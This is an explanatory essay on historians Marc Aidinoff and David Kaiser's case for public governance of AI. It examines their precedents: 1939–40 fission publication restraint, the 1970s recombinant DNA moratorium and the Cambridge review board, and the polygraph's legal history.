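# Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser on historical precedents for governing AI

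## Who are Aidinoff and Kaiser, and what do they argue?

Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser are historians of science who argue that the public can and must govern artificial intelligence, as it has helped govern earlier technologies. They published the argument twice in 2024, as a footnoted book chapter, *We've Been Here Before*, and as a shorter essay, *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in the policy magazine Issues in Science and Technology. Both open with the claim that people can govern technologies because people make them. A few lines later, they add that technical experts who police themselves never do enough to earn lasting public trust.

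Aidinoff and Kaiser draw on three histories: the early nuclear weapons complex of the 1940s and 1950s, biotechnology and biomedicine in the 1970s, and a century of forensic technology in the United States, from the polygraph to facial recognition. They conclude that self-policing is not enough, that oversight must extend beyond the research community, and that reviews must be repeated as a technology and its uses change.

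The fact that people make technology does not by itself show that they can govern it. People also make traffic jams and arms races, and they don't govern either very well. The argument makes more sense as a reply to those who talk as if technology developed on its own and citizens could only get out of the way. Whether governing works is a historical question, and the record Aidinoff and Kaiser assemble is mixed. They want the public to have a real part in oversight, and they don't think government control is enough. US officials controlled nuclear knowledge very tightly after 1945, and Aidinoff and Kaiser treat this as a warning, partly because officials used the secrecy rules to silence critics.

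Aidinoff and Kaiser use "self-policing" for limits that researchers or developers set on their own work, without outside enforcement. Its best-known form is the voluntary moratorium, a pause that people agree to but are not legally required to keep. A moratorium can apply to publications or to experiments. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to withhold publications on nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, but did not ask them to stop their experiments. In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and colleagues asked for a halt to certain experiments in the new field of recombinant DNA (rDNA), which joins genetic material from different sources.

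Aidinoff and Kaiser write in their introduction that self-policing is "never enough" to sustain public trust. In their conclusion they say, a little more mildly, that voluntary moratoriums have "rarely (if ever)" proved sufficient, especially once a technology has left the laboratory. Three histories can support "rarely" but cannot establish "never," so the milder claim is the better one to hold them to.

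### Two historians, one with a White House post

Aidinoff studies how computers changed American government. He wrote his MIT doctoral thesis, *A More Updated Union*, on the computerized welfare state, with Kaiser as his advisor. In 2019, while still a doctoral student, he told MIT News that he was looking for the links between people's beliefs about technology and governments' welfare and economic policies. His forthcoming book, *Rebooting Liberalism*, covers the computerization of welfare administration from 1974 to 2004.

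Aidinoff was also chief of staff and senior advisor at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from 2021 to 2023, according to *Marc Aidinoff*, a profile from the Institute for Advanced Study, the Princeton research center he joined afterwards. He helped lead a team of 150 people whose projects included the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of nonbinding recommendations that the office issued in October 2022. In it, the office advised designers of automated systems to test them for unequal effects before and after release, make their decisions easier to explain, and put clear oversight in place, among other things.

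Aidinoff was at the Institute when the essay and the chapter came out. He is now an assistant professor of the history of science at Harvard, according to Harvard University's *Marc Aidinoff*. He also co-wrote *Auditing AI*, an open-access book published by MIT Press in 2026. The Berkman Klein Center's *Auditing AI* (2026) describes the book as a case for robust audits of AI systems and a guide to acting on the results. An audit is one practical way to carry out the kind of review that he and Kaiser called for two years earlier.

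Kaiser is a physicist and a historian, with a Harvard doctorate and an MIT professorship in each subject. According to MIT's *David Kaiser*, he studies the history of American physics during the Cold War and also works on the early universe and experiments on quantum entanglement, the correlation between particles that persists when they are far apart. MIT News reported that his three-year term as an associate dean for the social and ethical responsibilities of computing at MIT ended in August 2022.

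Much of this background shows up in the footnotes. Kaiser edits MIT's series of case studies on computing and ethics, and the chapter cites four of them. He also edited the 2010 volume that contains the historian John Durant's account of the rDNA dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Durant's name appears in eight of the chapter's 54 notes. The nuclear pages rely similarly on Alex Wellerstein's history of secrecy, and the polygraph pages on Ken Alder's history of the lie detector. The chapter therefore synthesizes published scholarship, some of it Kaiser's own, rather than reporting new archival finds. Aidinoff and Kaiser's original contribution is to combine these histories and apply them to AI.

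The argument about self-policing predates the current interest in AI. In December 2012, Kaiser and the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno published a comment in Nature titled "Self-Censorship Is Not Enough." Aidinoff and Kaiser cite it when they argue that the biologists' restraint was only a small part of how rDNA rules came about. Their first principle, "Self-policing is not enough," differs from that title by one word.

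### A background paper for a retreat

The two texts began as one commissioned paper. Jamieson, Mazza and Kearney recount in *Overview and Context*, the book's introduction, that three hosts invited just over two dozen experts in the summer of 2023 to discuss governing AI, particularly in scientific research. The hosts were Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences; Kathleen Hall Jamieson, director of the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania; and David Lane, president of Sunnylands, a trust that holds meetings of scientific and medical leaders at its site in Rancho Mirage, California. The group met online on November 29 and 30, 2023, and in person at Sunnylands from February 8 to 10, 2024.

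The invitation letter listed topics for several background papers that participants would receive. Aidinoff and Kaiser were assigned the first, a historical perspective on how society had prepared for and managed transformative technologies. Other authors covered ethics, existing governance frameworks, equity and the technical state of AI. Kaiser also attended the retreat, as did David Baltimore, one of the biologists behind the 1974 call for a moratorium. Baltimore spoke to the group about how scientists had handled later controversies such as human genome editing.

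The essay appeared on May 21, 2024, as a digest of the commissioned paper. The full chapter followed on November 26, when the University of Pennsylvania Press published *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science*, edited by Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza. The book is also free to read online. (Harvard's profile of Aidinoff dates the book to 2025, but the publisher dates it to 2024.) MIT was funding short papers on generative AI at around the same time, but this work is not among the 27 proposals in MIT News' *MIT scholars awarded seed grants to probe the social implications of generative AI* or the 16 in its *Second round of seed grants awarded to MIT scholars*.

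The retreat's working group published an editorial in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences on the same day the essay appeared. Kaiser was one of the editorial's 24 authors, according to *Biographies of Framework Authors, Paper Authors, and Editors*, an appendix to the book; Aidinoff was not. The editorial urged scientists to disclose their own use of AI in research, verify and document AI output, attend to ethics and equity, and support continuing oversight and public engagement. It also called for the National Academies to set up a strategic council to issue guidance.

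That is much closer to self-regulation than what Aidinoff and Kaiser argue in their chapter. The difference is clearest in the two accounts of Asilomar, the California conference of February 1975 where life scientists proposed safety rules for rDNA research. In their introduction, Jamieson and colleagues write that Asilomar "confirmed the importance of transparency and self-regulation among scientists." Three chapters later, Aidinoff and Kaiser use the same meeting to argue nearly the opposite, advising an audience of eminent scientists not to expect to settle these matters by themselves.

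### What is in one version and not the other

Both texts make mostly the same argument, and many sentences are identical. The chapter covers more law and medicine. Only the chapter discusses the US rules that protect people who take part in research, which Aidinoff and Kaiser present alongside the rDNA story as a second case of scientists having to negotiate with nonscientists. It also discusses *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the 1993 ruling that gave judges a larger role in screening scientific testimony, which the essay leaves out. The essay mentions "high-profile mistakes" in fingerprint identification only in general terms, while the chapter gives a specific example, the wrongful jailing of an Oregon lawyer after the Madrid train bombings of 2004.

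The essay's nuclear section has a more topical opening than the chapter's, starting with the commentators who want a "Manhattan Project" for AI, after the secret US program that built the first atomic bombs. In both versions, Aidinoff and Kaiser write that reviews work best when they build on existing civic institutions and civil rights. In the essay, but not the chapter, they add that civic organizations with long records of advancing rights "must have an empowered role" in the process. They do not say what power that would be (a vote, a veto, a seat on a panel), which would matter a great deal to anyone trying to set up such a review.

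The two versions also differ in smaller points of wording. In the chapter, the three principles are meant to inform how the scientific community "leads" AI governance, while in the essay scientists "contribute" to it. "Contribute" fits the thesis better, since Aidinoff and Kaiser insist in both versions that scientists never had sole control over the earlier technologies. They are also more cautious about success in the essay, where they write that scientists and their partners have established working rules "at times," a qualification missing from the matching sentence in the chapter.

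### Why three analogies instead of one

People who look to history for help with AI usually pick a single episode, and Aidinoff and Kaiser think the choice is nearly always the Manhattan Project or Asilomar. Relying on one analogy tends to build in a conclusion. Anyone who starts from Asilomar is already inclined to think that responsible scientists can resolve the problems among themselves. The Manhattan Project poses a different problem, because people who invoke it may want opposite things. Aidinoff and Kaiser point out that some mean a huge coordinated push to overcome technical obstacles, while others mean strict control over information.

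Their alternative is to compare several imperfect analogies and learn from where each one fails to fit. For example, the wartime bomb program needed vast plants at remote sites and materials that a government could ration and guard, while biologists could do rDNA experiments with benchtop equipment in an ordinary university building, with neighbors across the street. Controls that suited the bomb program would have made little sense for rDNA, and the neighbors had a claim to be heard that nobody had made at the desert sites. AI resembles both cases in part, which neither analogy would show alone. Training the largest models takes enormous data centers, which are hard to hide, but anyone who gets hold of a finished model can copy it like any other file.

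The inventors' attitudes also varied. Szilard and Berg tried early on to put limits on their fields, but John Larson, who developed the polygraph in Berkeley in 1921, was eager to see it used and took it straight to the police. His case is a reason not to assume that scientists will usually raise the alarm.

In the chapter, though not in the essay, Aidinoff and Kaiser also sort the histories by scale. Nuclear weapons made people think about national and global security, rDNA about the health of local communities, and forensic technology about the civil rights of individuals. The scale affects who needs to be involved. A treaty between governments doesn't help a man whom the police have arrested on a false facial recognition match, and a city council can do little about an arms race. The scheme is rough, since the chapter discusses the rules on medical research under local health even though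 they protect individuals. It is useful for AI because the same technology can raise problems at all three scales at once, and a body suited to one scale may not address the others.

Aidinoff and Kaiser give no rule for choosing these three histories over others, and all three are mainly American. A different selection produces different lessons. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organization RAND, compared nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and drew three other themes: the need for agreement on norms, the difference between governing physical and nonphysical assets, and the role of partnerships between government and business. These themes don't contradict Aidinoff and Kaiser, but someone who began with encryption would probably worry first about whether rules can restrict something that exists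 only as information, while someone who began with the polygraph would worry about employers and the police.

Aidinoff and Kaiser also make less use of "disanalogies" than they promise. They write that these can clarify the options for AI, but they mostly contrast one historical case with another, and they concede only in passing that AI "might be" a distinct technological phenomenon. A skeptic could fairly ask why lessons from fission or gene splicing should apply to software that plans and acts for itself. The best answer available to them is that their lessons are mostly about people: how far researchers can foresee the uses of their own work, how officials behave once they hold secrets, and how readily police chiefs and employers adopt a machine with scientific prestige. Those habits could well outlast a change of technology. The details of the 1939 and 1975 episodes, in which two groups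 of scientists tried to slow down their own fields, can help settle whether the habits persisted even from one to the other.

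## What happened when scientists tried to restrain nuclear physics and gene splicing?

Leo Szilard's attempt to keep nuclear fission research secret in 1939 failed in about nine weeks. In 1940, American physicists tried again and mostly succeeded. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe the failure but omit the success, which matters to their claim that scientists can't adequately police themselves.

### Szilard and the journals

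A neutron can split a uranium nucleus and release energy. If each split also frees enough neutrons to cause another, the result is a chain reaction, which could drive a power plant or a bomb. Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about such reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 article by Weart that draws on letters and interviews, describes what Szilard did when he heard about fission in January 1939. He first urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, warning that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and promising to cable if American physicists agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so in March the French published their finding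 that fission does release neutrons.

A few days later Fermi agreed, against his own judgment, to delay Columbia's papers. Once he learned of the French note, he saw no point in the delay. On March 31 Szilard's circle cabled Paris with a more practical scheme. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but editors would hold off printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it, though he doubted it could work.

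Joliot refused in early April. In Issues in Science and Technology, Aidinoff and Kaiser blame "credit-hungry physicists," which is a little unfair to him. His team did fear losing credit, but Weart reports that Joliot also disliked secrecy in principle, needed discoveries to attract money for nuclear power, and doubted that private manuscripts would stay out of German and Soviet hands. A garbled news release had also convinced the French that Americans had already published the key result. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official US account of the bomb project, blames a letter in the Physical Review instead. The refusal of this one laboratory ended the plan. On April 22 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

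The 1940 effort had no more official backing than the earlier one. When Szilard raised secrecy at a meeting of the federal uranium committee that April, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee that he chaired. Two Berkeley physicists had just published a first step toward plutonium, drawing protests from as far away as Britain, and the editors agreed to Breit's request. Within weeks, his committee controlled American publication on fission, well over a year before the United States entered the war. Bernstein notes in *Secrets* that Glenn Seaborg's group sent the *Physical Review* two letters on its discovery of plutonium, and that the details did not appear until after the war.

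So scientists can restrain themselves, at least for a while, but the conditions in this case were unusual. France was falling to the German army, nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, and nobody had to stop doing experiments. Szilard had proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, since they had the most to lose. Aidinoff and Kaiser's milder wording, "rarely," allows for such a case.

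The restraint also alerted some of the people it was meant to keep uninformed. Igor Kurchatov and his Soviet colleagues noticed that papers on fission had dwindled in the Physical Review, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed their government harder. Aidinoff and Kaiser present this as a side effect of Szilard's 1939 scheme. But according to Smyth, publication continued freely for about another year after that scheme collapsed, so Breit's committee more likely caused the gap Kurchatov saw. If so, the restraint backfired because it succeeded in keeping papers out of print. The gap was also hard to hide. TIME reported during the war that the Physical Review had so little nonsecret research to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one.

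### What the graphite secret was worth

The best-known argument that the silence did some good concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water and graphite, which is a form of carbon. In April 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi to withhold the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, took Szilard's side. The following January, Walther Bothe in Heidelberg tested German graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German programme turned to heavy water, which was very scarce, and never got enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and *Piles of piles* (2020)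 also traces Germany's dependence on Norwegian heavy water to Bothe's error.

More recent work makes this much less likely. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reexamined the wartime reports and simulated Bothe's experiment. They found that his graphite, the purest that Germany made in large quantities, really was impractical for a reactor. It contained about seven parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons. By their corrected figures, the German graphite absorbed nearly twice as much as the best graphite in Fermi's first reactor, at 7.7 millibarns against 4.1. A millibarn is a unit for how readily a nucleus captures a neutron. The Americans owed much of their advantage to an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany's imports of American coke had ended in January 1940, before Fermi and Anderson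 made their measurement, and its steel mills needed whatever coke was left. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), also thought that Bothe had measured correctly but on impure graphite.

Withholding Fermi's figure probably did little to hold Germany back. The figure was 3.0 millibarns, and Werner Heisenberg had already predicted exactly that in a report to the German army in December 1939. Publication would have given the Germans experimental support for their guess, and might have sent them looking for impurities sooner. But the physicist Wilhelm Hanle found the boron contamination anyway in 1941. When the army reviewed the programme in February 1942, its officials knew about the contamination and judged that nobody could make purer carbon in practice.

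The case for silence about plutonium is somewhat stronger. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton predicted that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could undergo fission, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing the paper. It might have given the Germans a valuable clue, but they would have needed a working reactor to exploit it, and they never had one.

### Secrecy becomes law

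The distinction between restricting publication and restricting research disappeared in June 1942, when the Allies combined their scattered nuclear studies in the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves compartmentalized the work to limit how much any one person could learn about the whole. The FBI and military intelligence checked researchers' backgrounds. Secret plants in Tennessee and Washington State produced the material for the bombs.

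Congress kept much of this system in peacetime. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 moved the nuclear complex from the War Department to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, but made whole categories of nuclear information "born secret." Such information was secret by default until officials reviewed and released it. Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, calls the act's legal category for it, "restricted data," new and sweeping. The act also gave the government a monopoly on fissile material, which in effect shut private companies out of nuclear power until Congress loosened the law in 1954.

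Aidinoff and Kaiser describe several harms. Soon after the Federation of Atomic Scientists won its campaign for civilian control, the FBI and the House Committee on Un-American Activities went after its members with leaks and allegations of Communist sympathies. Officials often cited national security to deny the accused scientists' lawyers access to information. In the decade after the war, anti-communist investigations hit young nuclear physicists harder than members of any other academic discipline. Secrecy also blocked legitimate research, discouraged private investment and strained relations with Britain, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building fission and fusion bombs within a few years.

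The political abuse is the best-supported item on this list, because it happened to identifiable people, some of them in well-documented hearings. The failure to stop proliferation is harder to interpret. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project during the war, so secrecy didn't fully protect the project, but we can't tell from this how quickly the Soviets would have built a bomb if the Americans had published more. Aidinoff and Kaiser also suggest that overzealous secrecy accelerated the arms race. They cite two histories but don't explain how secrecy would have done so, so the "arguably" in both versions is appropriate.

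Their account of nuclear research also ends in the 1950s, just as governments were starting to try another kind of control. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, sends inspectors to civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody has diverted material to weapons, and most countries accept its inspections under the Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968. Omitting these safeguards makes the nuclear record look worse than it is. It also leaves out a precedent that would help Aidinoff and Kaiser's case, since regular inspection by outsiders is much closer to what they recommend than classification is.

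### Biologists stop work

Paul Berg of Stanford and his colleagues asked for more than Szilard had. In the spring of 1974 they met in David Baltimore's office at MIT to consider what could go wrong with rDNA. Dangerous bacteria might become resistant to antibiotics, or harmless ones might acquire genes that cause cancer. Baltimore recalled a few months later that even simple scenarios on paper were "frightening enough" that the group did not want anyone to do certain experiments. They published their call for a voluntary moratorium that July in Science, Nature and the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, and it won considerable support from other biologists.

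At Asilomar in February 1975, a group made up almost entirely of life scientists recommended extending the pause for a time and proposed a way to match each kind of experiment to suitable containment facilities. In June 1976 the federal government issued guidelines that drew heavily on this advice. They applied to researchers with money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Judged by what Berg's group had set out to do, this was a success.

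Many people who lived near the laboratories had not heard of any of it until Harvard decided to renovate a building for rDNA work at a higher level of containment. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for a parking lot, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. He called a public hearing at City Hall for June 23, 1976, the same day that federal officials announced the NIH guidelines. Hundreds of people came, and the hearing ran until about 2 a.m., according to Shugart (2026) in *Cambridge Once Fought Harvard’s DNA Research. Now There’s a Play About It*. When councilors asked whether the risk was zero, the scientists answered in probabilities, which went over badly. Councilor David Clem asked why it wasn't common sense to do the work somewhere with fewer people around.

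The biologists' caution had helped alarm the city. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for private companies, told the local news site Cambridge Day in 2026 that he admired the scientists for pausing, but that people took the pause as an admission of guilt and a sign of real danger. Kurchatov had reasoned similarly about the American journals. In both cases, by holding back, scientists alerted outsiders to a danger they were not ready to discuss with them.

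### Seven residents and an ordinance

Cambridge imposed a six-month halt on recombinant DNA research and asked a new citizens' board, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board (CERB), to consider the question. According to Cambridge Day, its seven members included a nun who worked as a hospital nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a physician. None had experience in biological research. They met twice a week for four months and ran the proceedings rather like a jury trial. Some evenings Harvard and MIT researchers explained their experiments, and other evenings the board staged debates over rival safety proposals. If the board failed to produce rules the city council could accept, the researchers faced a complete ban.

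In December the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some local additions. According to *One city's concern*, a newspaper report from February 1977, its members made this recommendation even though they had concluded that nobody properly knew the risks or the advantages.

The council adopted the ordinance unanimously in early February 1977, with Vellucci voting in favor. It created a five-person Cambridge Biohazards Committee and required regular inspections of rDNA laboratories, going beyond the federal rules. In GBH News' *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), however, Clem recalls that the council merely ruled out germ warfare research in a laboratory at P4, the highest containment level, and held privately funded researchers to the NIH standards. Jonathan King, an MIT professor who had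 testified about the dangers, told GBH News that he would have liked stronger rules but considers these a step forward for public health.

Clem's recollection bears on a dispute over Asilomar. Jamieson and colleagues see it as a success for self-regulation, while Aidinoff and Kaiser see it as a small part of a larger public process. Jamieson and colleagues have the better case on the content of the safety rules, because the NIH built its guidelines on the Asilomar recommendations and CERB kept those guidelines as its starting point after four months of argument. The public process involved many more people and hours, but it led to few changes in the science.

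Still, the scientists at Asilomar could not inspect anyone's laboratory, bind a private company or speak for the people who lived near the laboratories. The term "self-regulation" also fits poorly, since the NIH could make following its rules a condition of its grants. Asilomar supplied good technical advice, and government bodies turned it into rules that other people had reason to trust.

The conference still has a powerful reputation. In its coverage of the fiftieth anniversary, Connecticut Public (2025) quotes a description of it as "legendary" and "mythical." Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, copied some of the conference's faults along with its name by holding an invitation-only conference, issuing principles and later calling for a pause so that experts could develop rules. Berg and Baltimore came to stress openness,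 writing with their cosigners in a later letter about gene editing that public trust "requires ongoing transparency and open discussion" (quoted in Gizmodo). Transparency and discussion give the public much less power than Cambridge residents had in 1976, when they could have said no.

### Did the rules bring the biotech industry?

Aidinoff and Kaiser write that with the ordinance in place, Cambridge "quickly became a biotechnology juggernaut." The boom did follow the ordinance, although Biogen, one of the pioneering companies, did not open its first US facility there until 1983. It is less clear whether the rules helped cause the boom.

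The best evidence that they did comes from Phillip Sharp, the MIT biologist who co-founded Biogen. He told GBH News that the guidelines were settled, that the city would let companies work under the same ones as the universities, and that this "took away a lot of uncertainty." Clem, who later became a leading developer of laboratory buildings in the city, also says that companies came because the rules were established. Both were in a position to know, but they were looking back after nearly fifty years on a process that had turned out very well for them, and Sharp and his wife helped pay for the anniversary events where people retold the story.

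Scheffler (2023) gives a fuller explanation in *David Clem*. Young biotech companies wanted to be within walking distance of the universities so they could draw on researchers' unwritten know-how and reassure recruits that joining a company didn't mean leaving academic science. East Cambridge had cheap former factories next to MIT. Clem and his partners mortgaged their homes to convert one, and tax credits lowered the cost of such renovations. Later developers raised far larger sums from investors around the world. None of this depended on the ordinance. Ann Arbor, Bloomington and Princeton also held civic reviews of rDNA research, but none became the center of the world's densest biotech cluster.

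The ordinance probably helped by making the rules predictable, in a place that already had most of what the industry needed. Aidinoff and Kaiser's broader argument can hold even if the ordinance didn't help. Contrary to what critics often predict, public oversight plainly didn't drive research out of Cambridge, even after the city set stricter rules for companies than for universities. About 130 biotech companies now hold permits there, according to Cambridge Day.

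The industry's success also created problems for people living nearby. In 1998 Clem proposed a laboratory complex on land where many residents wanted a park. Opponents filed appeals and suits, and he threatened to sue individual residents over the delays. Scheffler adds that the neighborhoods closest to the laboratories that helped fight COVID had some of the city's worst inequality and pandemic mortality. CERB had given residents a say over biological hazards, but not much say over rents, land or who could afford the new medicines.

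Meanwhile, the NIH relaxed its federal guidelines in steps from the late 1970s as biologists gained experience and came to think that the early fears had been too great. Neer recalls people realizing that genes had been recombining in nature all along, and Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from the research, in Cambridge or anywhere else. Nobody had that experience to go on in 1976, so a six-month delay was a small sacrifice for finding out under controlled conditions, even if the moratorium and the hearings could seem like an overreaction in hindsight. The loosening also shows that repeated review doesn't have to mean ever more regulation. Cambridge kept its committee, now the Cambridge Biosafety Committee, even as the work became routine.

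In June 2026 the MIT Museum and Central Square Theater restaged the 1976 hearing as a play, *No Recombination Without Representation*, in the original council chamber. On June 12 the museum held a daylong symposium on the debate. In the invitation, Hadley (2026) listed Clem and Scheffler among the speakers and asked who raises the alarm about a new technology, how institutions respond and how they keep the public's trust. Cambridge USA's *Existential Risk, Emerging Technology, and Democracy* advertised a discussion ranging from rDNA to AI and synthetic biology.

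Michael John Gorman, the museum's director, went further in the Observer that July. In a passage that MIT News quotes, he offered CERB as a blueprint for governing AI, a "third path" between reckless acceleration and fearful prohibition. MIT Program in Science, Technology, and Society's *Michael John Gorman Publishes Op-Ed in the Observer* (2026) reproduces more of the article, including his claim that the citizens of 1976 "gave us both safety and the most innovative square mile on the planet." That credits seven residents with results that also depended on biology and real estate. Gorman acknowledges the main difficulty with his model, which is that rDNA was a problem in a handful of laboratories, while AI is already in clinics, courts and classrooms.

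## What happens when rules cover only the courtroom or the funded laboratory?

Cambridge could inspect its rDNA laboratories because they stayed in one place. The other technologies that Aidinoff and Kaiser discuss were used in more than one kind of institution, so a rule that worked in one did little in the others. American judges mostly kept the polygraph away from juries, while employers went on using it to screen job applicants. Federal rules protect people who take part in government-funded research, but a company can often train a face recognition system on the same people's photographs without asking them.

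Aidinoff and Kaiser describe the polygraph's spread outside criminal courts as "unchecked," and they think facial recognition is spreading the same way. They are right about the trend but overstate the lack of law. Congress banned most lie detector tests by private employers in 1988, and the European Union and some American cities and states now restrict police use of facial recognition. These laws did come late, and they have large gaps.

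### How the lie detector reached the police

Larson was a physiology student and a police officer when he built the polygraph, or "cardio-pneumo-psychograph." The psychologists William and Elizabeth Marston had already tried to detect lies from blood pressure, which William believed rose when a person lied. Larson improved on their method by recording the pressure as a continuous line, so that an operator could compare each response with the person's own baseline. In the spring of 1921 he tested the residents of a boardinghouse for 90 women, where a diamond had gone missing. One woman's blood pressure instead fell sharply during questioning, and she confessed after several more days of interrogation. The case showed that the machine could help the police get a confession, but not that it could detect a lie.

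August Vollmer, Berkeley's police chief, wanted the device for reasons that depended little on its accuracy. The public thought the police were corrupt and relied on hunches, and he expected a scientific instrument to improve their reputation. Reporters renamed it the "lie detector," which annoyed Larson, and by some accounts newspapers pushed police elsewhere to adopt it.

Larson, the machine's inventor, soon had doubts about it. According to *Frye's Backstory* (2014), an article in a journal of psychiatry and law, he wrote to Marston in the early 1920s offering records of people who had lied "without any appreciable change of blood pressure." His private letter did nothing to slow demand for the machine.

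### What judges kept out

In 1921 James Frye confessed to killing a doctor in Washington, D.C., then retracted his confession. Marston gave him a blood pressure test in jail and concluded that he was innocent. The trial judge would not let Marston testify, and the jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder in 1922. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the conviction in *Frye v. United States* on December 3, 1923. The judges required that the basis for expert scientific testimony have "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs," and found that the blood pressure test did not yet have that standing among physiologists and psychologists.

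Aidinoff and Kaiser get the substance right, but they put "general acceptability" in quotation marks when the court's phrase was "general acceptance." They also call Marston's method a polygraph test, but it relied on systolic blood pressure, and nobody had yet offered a court results from a more advanced machine such as Larson's.

The Frye test leaves judges to decide which field's acceptance of a method counts. Polygraph examiners, for example, accept the polygraph, while psychologists have been much harder to convince. In 1993 the Supreme Court ruled in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* that the Federal Rules of Evidence, enacted in 1975, had replaced the Frye test in federal courts. Federal judges now assess a method's reliability themselves. They can consider whether it has been tested, how often it errs, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether it is generally accepted.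 A December 2023 amendment to the rules clarified that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony meets the standard.

Many states kept the Frye test instead of adopting Daubert, and the polygraph has done badly under both. *Frye's Backstory* reports that 29 states exclude polygraph results altogether, while 15 admit them if both sides agree before the test. New Mexico admits them routinely.

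These rules also govern only what a jury hears. Police can still use a polygraph during an interrogation and tell a suspect, truthfully or not, that he has failed. If he then confesses, the jury may well hear the confession. So the polygraph can affect a trial even when the judge excludes its results.

### A million tests a year, and the law of 1988

In 1983 the Reagan administration was preparing to give many more polygraph tests to federal employees who handled secrets. A House committee asked Congress's scientific advisory agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, whether the tests worked. *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), the agency's report, found only limited evidence that they did. In ten field studies of criminal investigations, examiners on average correctly identified 86 percent of guilty people but also judged 19 percent of innocent people to be deceptive. That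 error rate ranged from zero to 75 percent across the studies. There was almost no research on using the polygraph to screen employees.

Screening can also flag far more innocent people than guilty ones. The Office of Technology Assessment gave the example of 1,000 employees, one of whom is leaking secrets, and a test that is right 95 percent of the time. The test will probably catch the leaker, but it will also flag about 50 of the 999 honest employees. The chance that a flagged employee is guilty is therefore 0.95 / (0.95 + 49.95), or about 2 percent. The same problem affects any search for one culprit in a large group, including a search of a million faces.

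Aidinoff and Kaiser cite the same Office of Technology Assessment report for how widely employers used the polygraph anyway. They write that more than a million tests a year were given outside the federal government just to determine employment. The Office put the total for all purposes at over a million and the number for employment at 300,000. Neither number is very firm. They came from different sources, and the 300,000 is hard to reconcile with the Office's statement that private employers appeared to account for most polygraph use.

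The report also shows that eighteen states and the District of Columbia already limited private polygraph testing, but employers could easily get around these limits. An employer could tell a worker that he was suspected of theft but would keep his job if he found some way to demonstrate his innocence.

Congress then passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which Aidinoff and Kaiser don't mention in either text. It bars most private employers from requiring or requesting that workers or job applicants take a lie detector test, and from punishing anyone who refuses. Workers can sue employers who break it. The act exempts federal, state and local governments, and it lets the federal government test some contractors' employees in national security work. Security firms and companies that make or distribute controlled drugs can test certain applicants. Any employer investigating a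 specific loss, such as a theft, can request a polygraph test from an employee who had access to the property and whom it reasonably suspects.

This omission is serious because an elected legislature outlawed most of the employment testing that Aidinoff and Kaiser describe. Yet they write in Issues in Science and Technology that the polygraph "has not been subject to the sorts of democratic oversight" that rDNA research received. They could have made a better argument by pointing out that the act came 67 years after Larson's first case and exempted the government employees whose testing had prompted the 1983 review.

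Government polygraph screening later shrank in at least one department. Aidinoff and Kaiser credit a 2003 review by the National Academies with helping to keep the polygraph out of courtrooms, but the review also affected government screening. In October 2006 the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, stopped using the polygraph to screen applicants and employees without a specific cause. The department said its new rules were more in line with the Academies' advice, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). Elsewhere the polygraph was still spreading. *The Limits of the Polygraph*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes new forensic uses with even less scientific support than the polygraph's traditional use in criminal trials.

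### Why fingerprinting went differently

Aidinoff and Kaiser contrast the polygraph with fingerprinting, which has had decades of training, standards and expert review. Their main example is a failure, the FBI's arrest of Oregon lawyer Brandon Mayfield after the Madrid bombings. A computer search had produced 20 possible matches for a fingerprint found in Spain, and FBI examiners wrongly settled on Mayfield's. Spanish police traced the print to someone else, and the FBI released Mayfield after about two weeks.

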